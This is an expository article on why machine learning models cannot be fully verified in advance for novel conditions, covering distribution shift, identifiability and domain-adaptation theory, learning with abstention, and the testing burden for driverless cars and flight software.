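# Why a machine learning model cannot be fully verified for novel conditions in advance, and how deployed systems can use context

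## What verification, novel conditions and context mean

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Before release, its developers measure how often it gives the right answer on examples they have collected. After release, it may face situations that differ from those examples. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes one such case, in which driverless taxis met dark traffic signals on street after street. Verification means establishing, by test or proof, that a system meets a stated requirement over a stated range of conditions. A novel condition is a situation that the data and specifications available before release did not represent. Context is information about the present situation that the system receives while it runs.

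### Training, risk and the held-out score

To train a model that sorts photographs into dogs and cats, developers gather photographs, label each one correctly, and set some aside as a held-out test set. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the model labels most of the remaining photographs correctly. The test photographs play no part in this adjustment, so a model that had only memorised its training photographs would do badly on them.

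When a trained model mistakes a cat for a dog, nobody can trace the error to a faulty line of code and fix it. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) concludes that a single failure does not prove the model is defective, and that testers must judge its quality by error rates over many cases.

The quantity behind those rates is risk, the average loss over a distribution. Loss is a score for one answer, in the simplest scheme 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. A distribution is a probability law that fixes how often each pairing of input and correct answer turns up. For a model $f$ and a distribution $P$,

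$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,\ell(y, f(x))\,]$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ the correct answer and $\ell$ the loss. With the 0-or-1 loss, risk is just the long-run error rate. Nobody can compute it exactly, because nobody holds every case that $P$ could produce. Developers estimate it by averaging the same loss over the held-out examples, and the estimate gets tighter as the number of examples grows.

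*A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (Cho, 2024) notes that this estimate assumes, among other things, that the examples are independent of each other. A fixed camera that identifies birds in a forest nearly meets this assumption, because each bird that appears depends little on the one before. A stock-price forecaster violates it once its owner trades on the forecasts, because the next stock of interest then depends on how the earlier trades went. Deploying a model can also change the data distribution. In an example from *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, a lender notices that applicants in Oxford shoes repay more often than applicants in sneakers. The lender starts basing loan decisions on footwear, and soon every applicant wears Oxfords without being any more creditworthy.

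The most important assumption here is that the deployment distribution, meaning the distribution of cases the model meets in use, is the same as the training distribution. An example from Wiesbrock shows what happens without it. Suppose a model recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and its maker has promised a German customer 90% accuracy. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86%. On Wiesbrock's figures, Germany has about three dogs to every four cats, so the model would score 90.7% on photographs taken at random there. One tester would pass the model and the other would fail it, though both measured correctly. They estimated the same model's risk under two different distributions, neither of which matches the customer's.

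Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the relation as a sum. If $P$ is the training distribution and $Q$ the deployment distribution, then

$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P\to Q}(f)$$

where the last term is the price of changing distributions. For the tester with 900 cats the measured error was 6% and the error in Germany would be 9.3%, so the price is 3.3 percentage points. More photographs in the same mix would pin down the 6% ever more precisely and leave the 3.3 points exactly where they were.

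A held-out set usually comes from the same collection as the training set, so it shares that collection's flaws. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company used blood from university students as its healthy samples. A model could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly, even on held-out samples, by detecting differences in age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption. Patients and healthy men of the same age would not have differed in those ways.

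### Covariate, label and concept shift

Any difference between the training and deployment distributions is a distribution shift. The usual way to sort shifts is by what stays fixed.

In covariate shift, some inputs become more or less common, while the correct answer for each input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. The brightness and contrast of the images change, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same.

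In label shift, the classes change in frequency while the inputs typical of each class stay the same. Cho's example is a model that diagnoses COVID-19 from coughs, temperature and other symptoms, trained in the winter of 2021, when infection was rampant, and still used in the winter of 2024, when it is much rarer. Infected people cough as they did before, but a cough is now weaker evidence of infection. Suppose, for illustration, that a set of symptoms appears in 60% of infected people and 10% of everyone else. If 30% of those examined are infected, a person with the symptoms has a 72% chance of being infected. If only 3% are infected, the chance is about 16%, but a model that learned the higher figure will still output 72%.

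In concept shift, the correct answer for the same input changes. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of soft drink names in the United States. In parts of the South, "coke" can mean any soft drink, while elsewhere it means one brand, so a system trained to take orders in one region can misread the same sentence in another.

Zhao calls these names diagnostic language and warns against naming a shift without checking that the supposedly stable part is stable. Anyone who calls a change "covariate shift" is claiming that the right answer for each input has stayed the same, and needs grounds for that claim.

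### Grades of novelty

The three shifts describe how a distribution has changed. Someone about to release a model also wants to know how much they can still learn from the old data, and answering that requires a slightly different classification.

The mildest kind of novelty is familiar inputs in new proportions. The testers had seen plenty of dogs and cats, but not in the German customer's proportions. Anyone who knows the new mix and the accuracy for each animal can calculate the new score without another test, which is how Wiesbrock got 90.7%.

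Unfamiliar inputs are worse because there is no old result to reweight. The standard correction for covariate shift weights each training example by the probability of meeting that input in deployment divided by the probability of meeting it in training. For an input that could not occur in training, the denominator is zero and, as Dive into Deep Learning notes, the weight would have to be infinite. Covariate shift therefore covers both a change in the mix of familiar inputs and the arrival of new ones, with degrees in between. Hodge and colleagues describe a traffic-sign detector built for European cars, whose designers did not plan for Chinese signs. They did plan for rare European signs, but the model may still not have learned a sign that appears in only a few training images.

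In other cases, the input is familiar but its right answer has changed. The soft-drink order is one example. Another is a tax question that a user asks a chatbot the day before a new law takes effect and again the day after. A stream of such inputs can match the training data perfectly while the model's answers go wrong. Detecting the errors requires either correct answers to compare against or information about the change.

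### Testing, proof and validation

*A Unified Framework for Structured Flow Modeling* (2026) gives the usual engineering distinction between verification, which checks whether the builders built the system right, and validation, which checks whether they built the right system. The *AI Risk Management Framework* from NIST, the American standards institute, takes its definition of validation from an ISO quality standard, which calls for objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for "a specific intended use or application". Evidence for either can come from tests, proofs or use in the field.

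Testing means running the model on chosen cases and comparing its answers with the correct ones. The results show which of those cases the model gets right, and they support a statistical estimate of its accuracy on other cases from the same distribution.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model meets a written property for every input in a defined set, including inputs that no one has tried. The property consists of a precondition, which defines the set of inputs, and a postcondition, which defines what the output must be. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between programs that attempt such proofs. In a simple task, the program is given a network that reads handwritten digits, an image of a digit, and a small threshold. The precondition admits every image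 that differs from the original by no more than the threshold, and the postcondition requires the network's answer to stay the same. The program must either prove that the property holds or produce an image that violates it. *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems*, a draft specification from the standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025), uses a similar property, that a picture of a dog must still be classified as a dog when it is made slightly lighter or darker. A proof of this property would not cover a drawing of a dog, because the precondition does not include one.

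Real-world validation tests whether a system serves its purpose in the environment where it is meant to work. A road trial can reveal conditions that nobody thought to write down, but only if they occur during the trial. Because real-world trials can be dangerous and are unlikely to include rare cases, ISO/IEC recommend simulation for the early rounds. However, developers must think of a condition before they can simulate it. ISO/IEC also point out that driverless cars have been tested on roads full of human drivers, but that as more of them are deployed, the traffic around them will increasingly consist of other driverless cars.

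To fully verify a model, someone would need a description of every condition it will meet, a requirement defining acceptable behaviour in each, and evidence covering all of them. A novel condition is by definition missing from the description. A proof can still cover inputs that nobody has pictured. For example, it might show that a controller never commands more than a certain speed, whatever its camera delivers. But whether that speed is safe on the road in front of the car depends on facts about the road that are not in the proof.

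Engineers do not normally attempt full verification in this sense. They state the conditions the system is meant to work in, called its operational design domain, which for a vehicle can include the kind of road, the weather and the time of day. Then they assemble what Hodge and colleagues describe as a safety case, a documented argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe within that domain. The acceptable level of safety varies by industry. The companion specification *Overview of testing AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2025) likewise has developers choose their tests according to the particular system's risks.

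The safety claims in such a case apply only while the system stays within its domain, as Hodge and colleagues state explicitly. Restricting the claims this way is reasonable for most products, but it gets harder as the domain grows. A car meant to drive anywhere has the whole world as its domain, so nothing can be excluded. Even a narrow domain has gaps that the training data did not cover, like the rare European sign.

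### Context and what a system can do with it

A running system can have information that its developers lacked. For a machine such as a car, ISO/IEC describe context as the machine's internal state and the surrounding conditions when it makes a decision. At an intersection, those conditions include other vehicles and pedestrians.

The easiest context to obtain is recent inputs without correct answers attached, which every deployed model receives. A system can use them to detect a change in the mix of inputs and, under covariate shift, to estimate the weights for the correction above. If the correct answers change but the inputs do not, the system cannot detect the change from the inputs alone.

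Labelled examples, which are inputs with their correct answers, are more informative and harder to get. A hospital might supply a few dozen of its own confirmed diagnoses, or a user might paste worked examples into a language model's prompt. Sometimes the answers are available without the inputs. Cho notes that surveys and rapid tests can measure how common COVID-19 currently is without anyone recording symptoms, and that this figure can replace the outdated one in the diagnosis model.

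Documents and notices describe the situation in words or data, such as the text of a new law, a revised map or an alert. Human replies answer questions the system has asked, and they take time to arrive. Waymo uses both. Its cars may request a confirmation check at an unlit traffic light, and after the San Francisco power cut the company began sending them more information about regional outages.

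A notice can help a model handle a change in the right answer for the same input, which unlabelled inputs cannot do. The right answer to an order for a "coke" depends on the place, but the order together with the name of the place has the same right answer everywhere. In symbols, the probability of $y$ given $x$ has changed, but the probability of $y$ given both $x$ and the context $c$ has not. The model can therefore treat the context as another part of the input, provided that the notice reports what changed and that the model learned in training how to use that information.

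A system can act on context in three ways. First, it can read the context as part of its input while its weights stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context learning when it changes how the model carries out a task. Second, it can update its weights or internal statistics during use, usually without correct answers to learn from. This is called test-time adaptation. Third, it can switch to a safer fallback, such as stopping or asking a person, when a runtime monitor signals that the model's outputs should not be trusted. Zhao mentions fallbacks for inputs that the system detects as unfamiliar.

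Reading context, updating weights and switching to a fallback each change what there is to verify. A model that only reads context is still the model the testers examined, but they examined it with only some of the documents and examples it may be given. A model that updates its weights is no longer the tested model after the first update, and ISO/IEC list such changes among the reasons why verification is difficult and may need repeating. A fallback requires less of the model, but it needs a monitor that detects trouble in time and a safe behaviour to switch to. Stopping is a safe behaviour for a warehouse robot but not for a car halfway across a junction.

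## Theory: why earlier data do not determine later accuracy

The last term in Zhao's sum, the added error from moving from the training distribution to the deployment distribution, is the number a developer would most like to know before release. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that a developer cannot work out the model's accuracy in deployment without a further assumption, even if they know the exact training distribution, including the answers, and the exact frequency of every input the model will meet in use. They would still not know $Q(y\mid x)$, the probability of each answer given the input in the new conditions.

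### One spam filter, three accuracies

A hypothetical spam filter flags every email that contains a link and passes the rest. Half of the training emails are spam. Links appear in 90% of the spam and 30% of the legitimate mail, so the filter classifies 90% of the spam and 70% of the legitimate mail correctly, and its accuracy is 80%. A new office then adopts the filter. There, 78% of emails contain a link, up from 60% in training, and none of the new emails have been labelled.

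One explanation is label shift. A larger share of the office's mail is now spam, but spam and legitimate mail each look the same as before. If $q$ is the new share of spam, then $0.9q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.78$, so $q = 0.8$. Accuracy is then $0.8\times 0.9 + 0.2\times 0.7$, or 86%.

Covariate shift would explain the 78% equally well. In that case, emails with links have become more common, but an email with a link is as likely to be spam as before. In the training data, 75% of the emails with a link were spam and 87.5% of the emails without one were legitimate. Accuracy is then $0.78\times 0.75 + 0.22\times 0.875$, or 77.75%.

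Under concept shift, the filter's later accuracy can be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Suppose the filter marks an email as spam only when it contains a link. If spammers stop using links and the office starts putting one in every signature, the filter will be wrong every time. If every spam email contains a link and no office email does, it will be right every time.

The unlabelled emails are identical in all three cases, so a million more of them would give a more precise estimate of the share with links (78%) but would not show whether the filter's accuracy is 86%, 77.75% or zero. Unlabelled data can occasionally rule out an explanation. If 95% of the emails had links, label shift alone could not be the cause, because even an office that received only spam would see links in 90%. Labels are far more useful. Spam makes up 92% of the linked emails under label shift and 75% under covariate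 shift, so someone who read fifty linked emails could usually tell which of the two had happened. But those emails do not exist until the filter is running in the office.

### The identifiability theorem

Garg and colleagues show in Proposition 1 that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in deployment is identifiable if and only if the training distribution, the new input frequencies, and any assumptions about the shift together leave exactly one possible $Q(y\mid x)$.

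One direction of the proof is easy, since if only one link is possible, the error is an average over known quantities. For the other direction, if two links both fit the information but differ on some inputs, a classifier could answer 0 wherever 1 is more probable under the first link than under the second, and answer 1 wherever it is less probable. On every input where the links differ, this classifier is more likely to be wrong under the first link than under the second. Its overall error therefore depends on which link is true, and the information doesn't determine that.

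Some classifiers are exceptions because their accuracy does not depend on where they are used. A filter that labeled each email by coin toss, for example, would be right half the time in any office, but it would not be useful.

It follows that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift (Corollary 1). A method computes its estimate from the available information, so it gives the same estimate in any two worlds where that information is the same, even though the true accuracies can differ. In the paper's example, two overlapping bell curves play the role that links play in the spam filter example, and any method that is right under covariate shift is wrong under label shift, and vice versa. The paper also states that every classifier's error differs between the two shifts. This is slightly too strong, because a classifier that guesses by coin toss has the same error under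 both, but the corollary needs only one classifier whose errors differ.

Each of these assumptions needs a further condition. Under covariate shift, the accuracy can be determined only if every new input could have occurred in training. Under label shift, the classes must produce distinguishable mixes of inputs. If links had been equally common in spam and legitimate mail, the equation for $q$ would have had no unique solution. Garg and colleagues propose a practical estimator, but their theorem implies that it must fail on some shifts.

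*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) describes the field as a search for assumptions that are approximately true in real problems and strong enough for an algorithm to exploit. Strengthening an assumption makes it less likely to be true, and the data do not determine which assumption to choose. A developer who finds out why links became more common in the office learns more about the filter's accuracy than one who collects another million unlabelled emails.

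### The Ben-David bound, term by term

If nobody can calculate the accuracy, perhaps somebody can at least put a limit on how bad it gets. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, trace this line of work to papers that Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in 2007 and 2010. The bound covers every rule $h$ in the class of rules a developer is choosing from:

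$$R_Q(h) \;\le\; R_P(h) + \mathrm{disc}(P,Q) + \lambda$$

The first term on the right is the error on the training distribution, which a held-out set estimates.

The second is the discrepancy. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the largest gap, over all pairs of rules in the class, between how often the two rules disagree on training inputs and how often they disagree on new inputs. It requires no labels, but it is hard to compute in general because the definition covers every pair.

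The third term, $\lambda$, is the joint error, which is the smallest sum of errors on $P$ and $Q$ that any single rule in the class achieves. Calculating it requires knowing the correct answers in deployment.

To prove the bound, let $f^*$ be the rule that achieves $\lambda$. In deployment, $h$ can be wrong only where $f^*$ is wrong or where the two differ. The rate at which they differ is at most $\mathrm{disc}(P,Q)$ higher in deployment than in training, and in training they differ only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

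With a single yes-or-no input, the spam filter can follow only four possible rules: flag emails with links, flag emails without them, flag everything, or flag nothing. For these four rules, the bound is as follows.

| What changed in the office | Training error | Discrepancy | Joint error $\lambda$ | Bound | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More spam (label shift) | 20% | 18% | 34% | 72% | 14% |
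| More links (covariate shift) | 20% | 18% | 42.25% | 80.25% | 22.25% |
| Links now mean legitimate mail (concept shift) | 20% | 18% | 72% | 110% | 100% |

The developer can estimate the first two columns of figures, but they are the same in every row, so all the variation comes from $\lambda$. The bound is also very loose here, since a limit of 110% on an error rate carries no information. Most of the later bounds that Redko and colleagues tabulate likewise include a term that nobody can estimate from the available data.

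### The impossibility theorems

In a separate 2010 paper, Ben-David and colleagues proved that making only the discrepancy or only the joint error in the bound small does not guarantee that a learner with labelled training data and unlabelled new inputs will do well under covariate shift.

Suppose a developer trains a spam filter on English emails, and the new office that will use it writes in Finnish. The class of rules available to the learner includes two that are perfect on English mail, but one marks every Finnish email as spam and the other marks every Finnish email as legitimate. Whichever is correct, one rule is perfect on both distributions, so the joint error (the lowest combined error any single rule achieves on the two) is zero. But the learner has the same data in both cases, so in at least one of them it will misclassify at least half the Finnish emails.

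For the other failure, suppose each email has a serial number, and every rule in the class flags the emails above some cut-off. The training emails have even numbers and are all spam, while the new emails have odd numbers. Any two rules disagree only on a run of consecutive numbers, which contains almost equal shares of the odd and even emails, so the discrepancy is close to zero. But the odd emails might all be spam or all be legitimate, and covariate shift holds either way because no number appears in both sets.

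According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), these hardness results mean that a guarantee under arbitrary shift requires either assuming some structure or letting the system decline to act on some inputs.

### Can a system learn to recognise novelty?

To decline at the right moments, a system has to recognise inputs from outside its training distribution, a task called out-of-distribution detection. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* when an algorithm can learn this task. The algorithm trains only on familiar data. At test time it receives a mixture of familiar and novel inputs in unknown proportions, and it must classify the familiar ones and flag the rest. Detection counts as learnable for a family of such mixtures if one algorithm, given enough training examples, gets as close as desired to the best available rule on every mixture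 in the family.

With no restriction on the family, detection is not learnable by any class that offers a real choice of rules, because familiar and novel inputs can overlap. When an input could be either, the best decision on it depends on how common novel cases are, and the training data contain none.

A second theorem covers the case without overlap. In ordinary learning, a class of rules is learnable when its VC dimension is finite, meaning there is a limit to how many inputs the class can label in every possible combination. Fang and colleagues proved that, for detection without overlap, a class with finite VC dimension is still not learnable if its rules can accept infinitely many inputs as familiar. For fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet that condition, but even a greyscale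 image of 100 by 100 pixels has $256^{10{,}000}$ possible values.

They also found conditions under which detection can succeed, including image problems where the novel images differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. They advise designing different detectors for different situations rather than expecting a universal one.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, thought these results too pessimistic, given how well detectors do on benchmarks. Fang and colleagues had required uniform learnability, in which a single sample size works for every distribution in the family. Garov and Chaudhuri also allowed non-uniform learnability, in which the algorithm still stops with a good rule, but the number of examples it needs depends on the distribution.

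Detection is non-uniformly learnable if every novel input lies more than some distance $\tau$ from every familiar one. A detector can then accept anything within $\tau$ of a training example and reject everything else. It never accepts a novel input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as examples accumulate. Detection is uniformly learnable if the familiar inputs also fit inside a region of known size. A similar result holds if the two kinds of input do not overlap and the probability density of one kind varies smoothly.

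Garov and Chaudhuri proved that detection is impossible when the only assumption is that familiar and novel inputs do not overlap, even in the relaxed, non-uniform sense and with no limit on the class of rules. This disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

With a trustworthy value of $\tau$, a developer can build a sound detector. But $\tau$ depends on novel inputs, and training data contain only familiar ones. Some novel cases also have a distance of zero. For example, a new law can change the right answer to a tax question while the question itself stays the same.

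### Declining single inputs or whole samples

Since 2020, theorists have shown that a learner can have guarantees under distribution shift if it may decline to predict and has unlabelled inputs from the new conditions. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) defines the two main models used in this work.

In PQ learning, which Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues introduced, the algorithm outputs a classifier $h$ and a selector $g$ that decides for each input whether to answer. If $f$ is the true labelling rule, the guarantees are

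$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}[\,g(x)=1 \text{ and } h(x)\ne f(x)\,]\le\varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_{x\sim P}[\,g(x)=0\,]\le\varepsilon.$$

The system rarely gives a wrong answer on the new distribution and rarely declines an input from the old one. The original algorithm, Rejectron, trains a classifier and then looks for other rules in the class that agree with it on the training data but disagree on the new inputs. Where such a rule exists, the training data do not determine the answer, so the selector declines.

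Nothing limits how often the system declines new inputs. If it answers only 5% of them and $\varepsilon$ is 5%, every answer it gives could be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

In testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), the algorithm either rejects the whole sample of new inputs or accepts it and outputs a classifier with error at most $\varepsilon$ on the new distribution. The definition requires the algorithm to accept when the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones, which rules out an algorithm that always rejects.

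Rejectron depends on a subroutine that finds the best-fitting rule in a class, a task that is NP-hard even for very simple classes. TDS learning was attractive because it could be faster. Efficient algorithms exist for halfspaces, rules that divide the inputs with a flat boundary, when the training inputs follow a well-behaved distribution such as a bell curve. Chandrasekaran and colleagues sped up the test by comparing the trained classifier only with nearby rules instead of comparing every pair of rules in the class. For regions bounded by several flat surfaces, it is enough to check whether too many new inputs fall close to the classifier's boundary, where a slightly different rule would give a different answer.

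*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient TDS algorithms for neural networks that predict numbers. In 2026, Klivans and colleagues proved that PQ and TDS learning are equivalent when the training distribution can be anything. When a TDS algorithm rejects a sample, the rejection is evidence that the old and new inputs differ, so one can extract a weak test that tells a single new input from a single old one slightly better than chance. Combining many such tests divides the inputs into regions, and the selector declines to predict in the regions that hold almost only new inputs. The equivalence also implies that, without assumptions on the training distribution, TDS learning of halfspaces is at least as hard as problems for which researchers had by then sought fast algorithms for decades without success.

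*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) presents a new PQ learner and a tolerant form of TDS learning, which must accept data with a small shift as well as data with no shift. *Learning When to Stop* extends PQ learning to sequences of actions, for a system that imitates an expert in an environment that may respond differently from the training environment. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (November 2026) considers what error to require when no rule in the class fits the data perfectly.

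In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026), inputs arrive one at a time and an adversary can insert its own. For linear classifiers with $p$ features, the number of wrong answers over $T$ rounds grows like $T^{3\alpha}$ and the number of needless abstentions like $p^{4.67}\,T^{1-\alpha}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Raising $\alpha$ lowers the limit on abstentions but allows more wrong answers. With $\alpha = 1/4$, both grow more slowly than $T$, so both rates eventually fall towards zero. But for ten features the factor $p^{4.67}$ is about 47,000, and the limit on abstentions exceeds the number of rounds until $T$ passes roughly $10^{18}$. The result shows that learning is possible in principle, but the limit is too large for an engineer to use.

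### When the certificate arrives

PQ and TDS learning both require unlabelled inputs from the new conditions. Chandrasekaran and colleagues separate a training phase, which can finish before release, from a testing phase, which cannot begin until those inputs are available. The certificate therefore cannot be issued before the new conditions occur. It also requires a reasonably large sample, and the distribution must stay stable long enough to collect one. A hospital that adopts a diagnostic model can collect a few thousand patient records before anyone acts on the model's output, but a self-driving car at its first unlit traffic signal has one input and a few seconds to act.

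One result of Klivans and colleagues qualifies this. If the learner can request the correct label of any point before release, including points that never occur in the training data, then for halfspaces it can locate the boundary accurately and fix a selector in advance. Whatever inputs arrive later, every answer the system gives is correct, except for a small chance that the learning procedure itself failed. This guarantee covers conditions nobody has met, but it requires the truth to be exactly a halfspace and somebody who can correctly label any conceivable input. How many of the new inputs the system will answer still depends on what those inputs are.

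All of these guarantees also rely on assumptions about the correct labels. The simplest versions assume that one rule in the class labels both the old and the new data perfectly, which excludes concept shift. The neural network version drops that assumption, but its error guarantee includes $\lambda$, the joint error from the Ben-David bound, which depends on labels the learner never gets. A TDS algorithm has to accept when the new inputs look the same as the old ones, even if their correct labels have changed.

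### Nickel's argument about social data

Companies that build recommender systems or language models usually test them on what people happened to click, rate or publish, rather than on a random sample of everything the system might face. In *No free delivery service*, Nickel (2024) argues more broadly that no method can use such data to validate a model for most of a complex social system, even if it corrects for biased sampling.

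The argument rests on counting unknowns. Film ratings can be arranged in a table with a row for each user and a column for each film, with most cells empty. If taste depends on $k$ independent factors, the table has rank $k$. When $k$ is 2, one rating from a user gives one equation in two unknowns. In general, filling in the table requires at least $k$ ratings for each user and each film, counting only a user's ratings of films that themselves have enough ratings, and a film's ratings from users who do. Otherwise, infinitely many complete tables fit the observed ratings perfectly and differ by any amount elsewhere. Nickel's Lemma 2 shows that if the true table is equally likely to be any of these, the probability that a test score comes within any fixed distance of the true error is zero.

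In social data, a few people and items account for most of the activity, so most users have too few ratings for validation. With parameters matched to a well-known dataset of book ratings, all users have enough ratings for a table of rank 8, but only 11.3% do for rank 20 and 0.2% for rank 100. Nickel also fitted 100 different tables of rank 50 to MovieLens, a standard set of 100,000 film ratings. All of them matched the known ratings almost exactly, but on half of the missing cells, two tables differed by 23% to 49% of the rating scale, depending on the pair. At rank 60, validation would be possible for 67% of the technicians but only 14% of the homemakers.

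Two of the assumptions strongly affect the result. First, the target is uniform over all pairs of user and item, so a model's prediction for a film that a user would never consider counts as much as its prediction for the film they choose tonight. Second, all tables that fit the data are equally likely, although anyone who knows about films would find some of them absurd. Nickel defends the second assumption on the grounds that a validation method should not rest on strong beliefs that it cannot check. That is reasonable if the aim is to certify a model, but less convincing if the aim is to describe what people can sensibly expect from one.

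The result shows that the recommendations lack a guarantee of accuracy, but they may still be good, since one of those 100 tables could be very close to the truth. Nickel accepts that valid inference remains possible for the kinds of cases people actually generate, and for users and items with enough connections. The argument also shows which ratings to collect next, namely those that would bring poorly connected users and films above the threshold.

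### The argument from non-ergodicity

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) go much further in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, arguing that artificial general intelligence is impossible because people and their environments are non-ergodic. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round, but almost every player loses about 5% a round in the long run.

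They first draw a modest conclusion from this about machine learning. If the process that generates the data is non-ergodic, so that the deployment distribution differs from the training distribution, a low test error "provides no guarantee as to future performance". Garg and colleagues' theorem fully supports this conclusion and does not use the concept of ergodicity.

Ergodicity is a poor stand-in for distribution shift. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time, and then tosses it forever. The process is non-ergodic, because any single history averages 90% or 10% heads while the average over all histories is 50%. Yet someone who has watched a hundred tosses can predict the next one with 90% accuracy. Landgrebe and Smith do say that their gambling example does not generalise to complex systems, and they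 would reply that living things are nothing like coins. That reply makes their argument depend on complexity, and the formal definition of ergodicity adds little to it.

Landgrebe and Smith also draw a larger conclusion, that no model will ever cope with open-ended environments. The lack of a guarantee does not establish this, because people have no guarantee in the same non-ergodic world, and Landgrebe and Smith hold that people respond to it adequately without preparation. To show that machines cannot do the same, they rely on a separate claim, that mathematics cannot model systems like the brain well enough.

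They also review flawed and contaminated benchmarks, but concede that these failures do not prove their thesis. They acknowledge that models still achieve measurable, though lower, scores on tests designed to resist contamination. They predict that machines will fail on tests built from continually renewed material that was absent from training. This is a claim about performance that needs to be checked by running such tests.

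## Statistics and formal proof: what a finite test or a proof can certify

A finite test can miss rare failures even when the deployment distribution matches the test distribution exactly. The failure rate that could go undetected depends on the number of trials.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a fraction $p$ of cases, and a tester runs $n$ independent trials. The probability that every trial succeeds is $(1-p)^n$. By convention, the tester rules out any failure rate at which a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest rate left standing satisfies

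$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly $-p$, which gives $p \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound the rule of three.

Suppose a chatbot answers 10,000 test prompts without one harmful reply. The bound on its failure rate is then 3 in 10,000. If people use it 100 million times a day, the test result is consistent with anything from zero to 30,000 harmful replies a day. Lowering the bound to one harmful reply a day would take 300 million test prompts without a harmful reply.

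Even the figure of 30,000 depends on how the tester chose the prompts. Ten thousand rewordings of the same fifty questions are not independent, and may provide little more evidence than fifty trials. The prompts also have to resemble real use, because the bound applies only to the distribution the test prompts were drawn from.

### Test-driving a car

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. If each mile counts as one trial, the distance needed without a single death is

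$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09\times 10^{-8})} \approx \frac{2.996}{1.09\times 10^{-8}} \approx 275\text{ million miles}.$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover about 274 million miles. Google's test fleet drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of completing those 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock therefore calculated the distances needed for fleets that do have accidents. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, for example, a developer needs to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

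| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row gives the developer an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A 50% chance of detecting a lower death rate would require 5 billion miles. If the cars were only 5% safer than people, the distance would rise to 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years of driving for the hundred cars. The human death rate used for comparison would also change during the test. It had already fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

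Road testing can measure crash rates at least roughly, but deaths, which matter most, are too rare to measure this way. Kalra (2017) told Congress in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits* that there was no proven, practical way to determine autonomous vehicles' safety before widespread use. Kalra compared the vehicles to teenagers, who need experience to become good drivers and endanger others while they get it. The testimony suggested exempting a small number of vehicles from the federal design standards at first, and raising the cap once those vehicles had been shown to be safe. Much of the evidence would then arrive after release. Driverless taxis have since driven far more miles than Google's test cars had by 2015, many of them with paying passengers.

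### The earlier argument about aircraft software

Aircraft engineers had faced the same problem long before. A common requirement for critical flight systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that no practical amount of testing could establish such a rate for software.

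They also rejected a popular shortcut, in which separate teams write versions of a program and the versions vote. If the versions failed independently, their failure rates would multiply, so each version would need only a modest test. But showing that they fail independently at such low rates would itself take an infeasible amount of testing.

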